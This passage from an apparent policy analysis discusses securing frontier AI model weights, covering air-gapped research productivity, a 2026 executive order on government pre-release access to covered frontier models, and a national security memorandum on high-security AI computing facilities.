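The skeptics may be right about training. The SL5 group plans to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap, which could settle much of this disagreement. A 5 percent loss in productivity would be easy to justify for a very dangerous model, but a 50 percent loss would probably lead developers to avoid isolation unless the government required it of all of them.

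### What US policy provided in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which AI models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

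The order doesn't require developers to get a license, and it sets no rules for where they keep their weights. The framework must allow for safeguards against hackers and insiders while the government has access. But the order doesn't specify whether "access" means asking the model questions or receiving a copy of it. If developers hand over copies, the government will have more weights to protect.

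Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the August 1 deadline for the framework but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, comes closer to providing protected computing. It gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a plan for supplying national security agencies with enough computing power. The plan should include new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", if there is money for them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the memorandum is "driving the buildout" of such facilities.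 The White House doesn't appear to have published the plan.

The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies. Agencies may help these companies vet staff, test their defenses and improve their data center security. Help with vetting would be most useful for training, where many researchers can't get clearances.

Neither the order nor the public part of the memorandum reserves protected capacity for a developer's weights. The only "strategic reserve" in the memorandum is a group of outside AI experts the government can call on. A classified annex, due within the same 90 days, might contain more, but developers can't plan around provisions they haven't seen.

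The new facilities could still shorten the second case if Congress pays for them and they have spare room. But they are meant for agencies that use AI, and a developer might not like the terms. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that moved its model into one of these facilities for protection might therefore be unable to withdraw it later.
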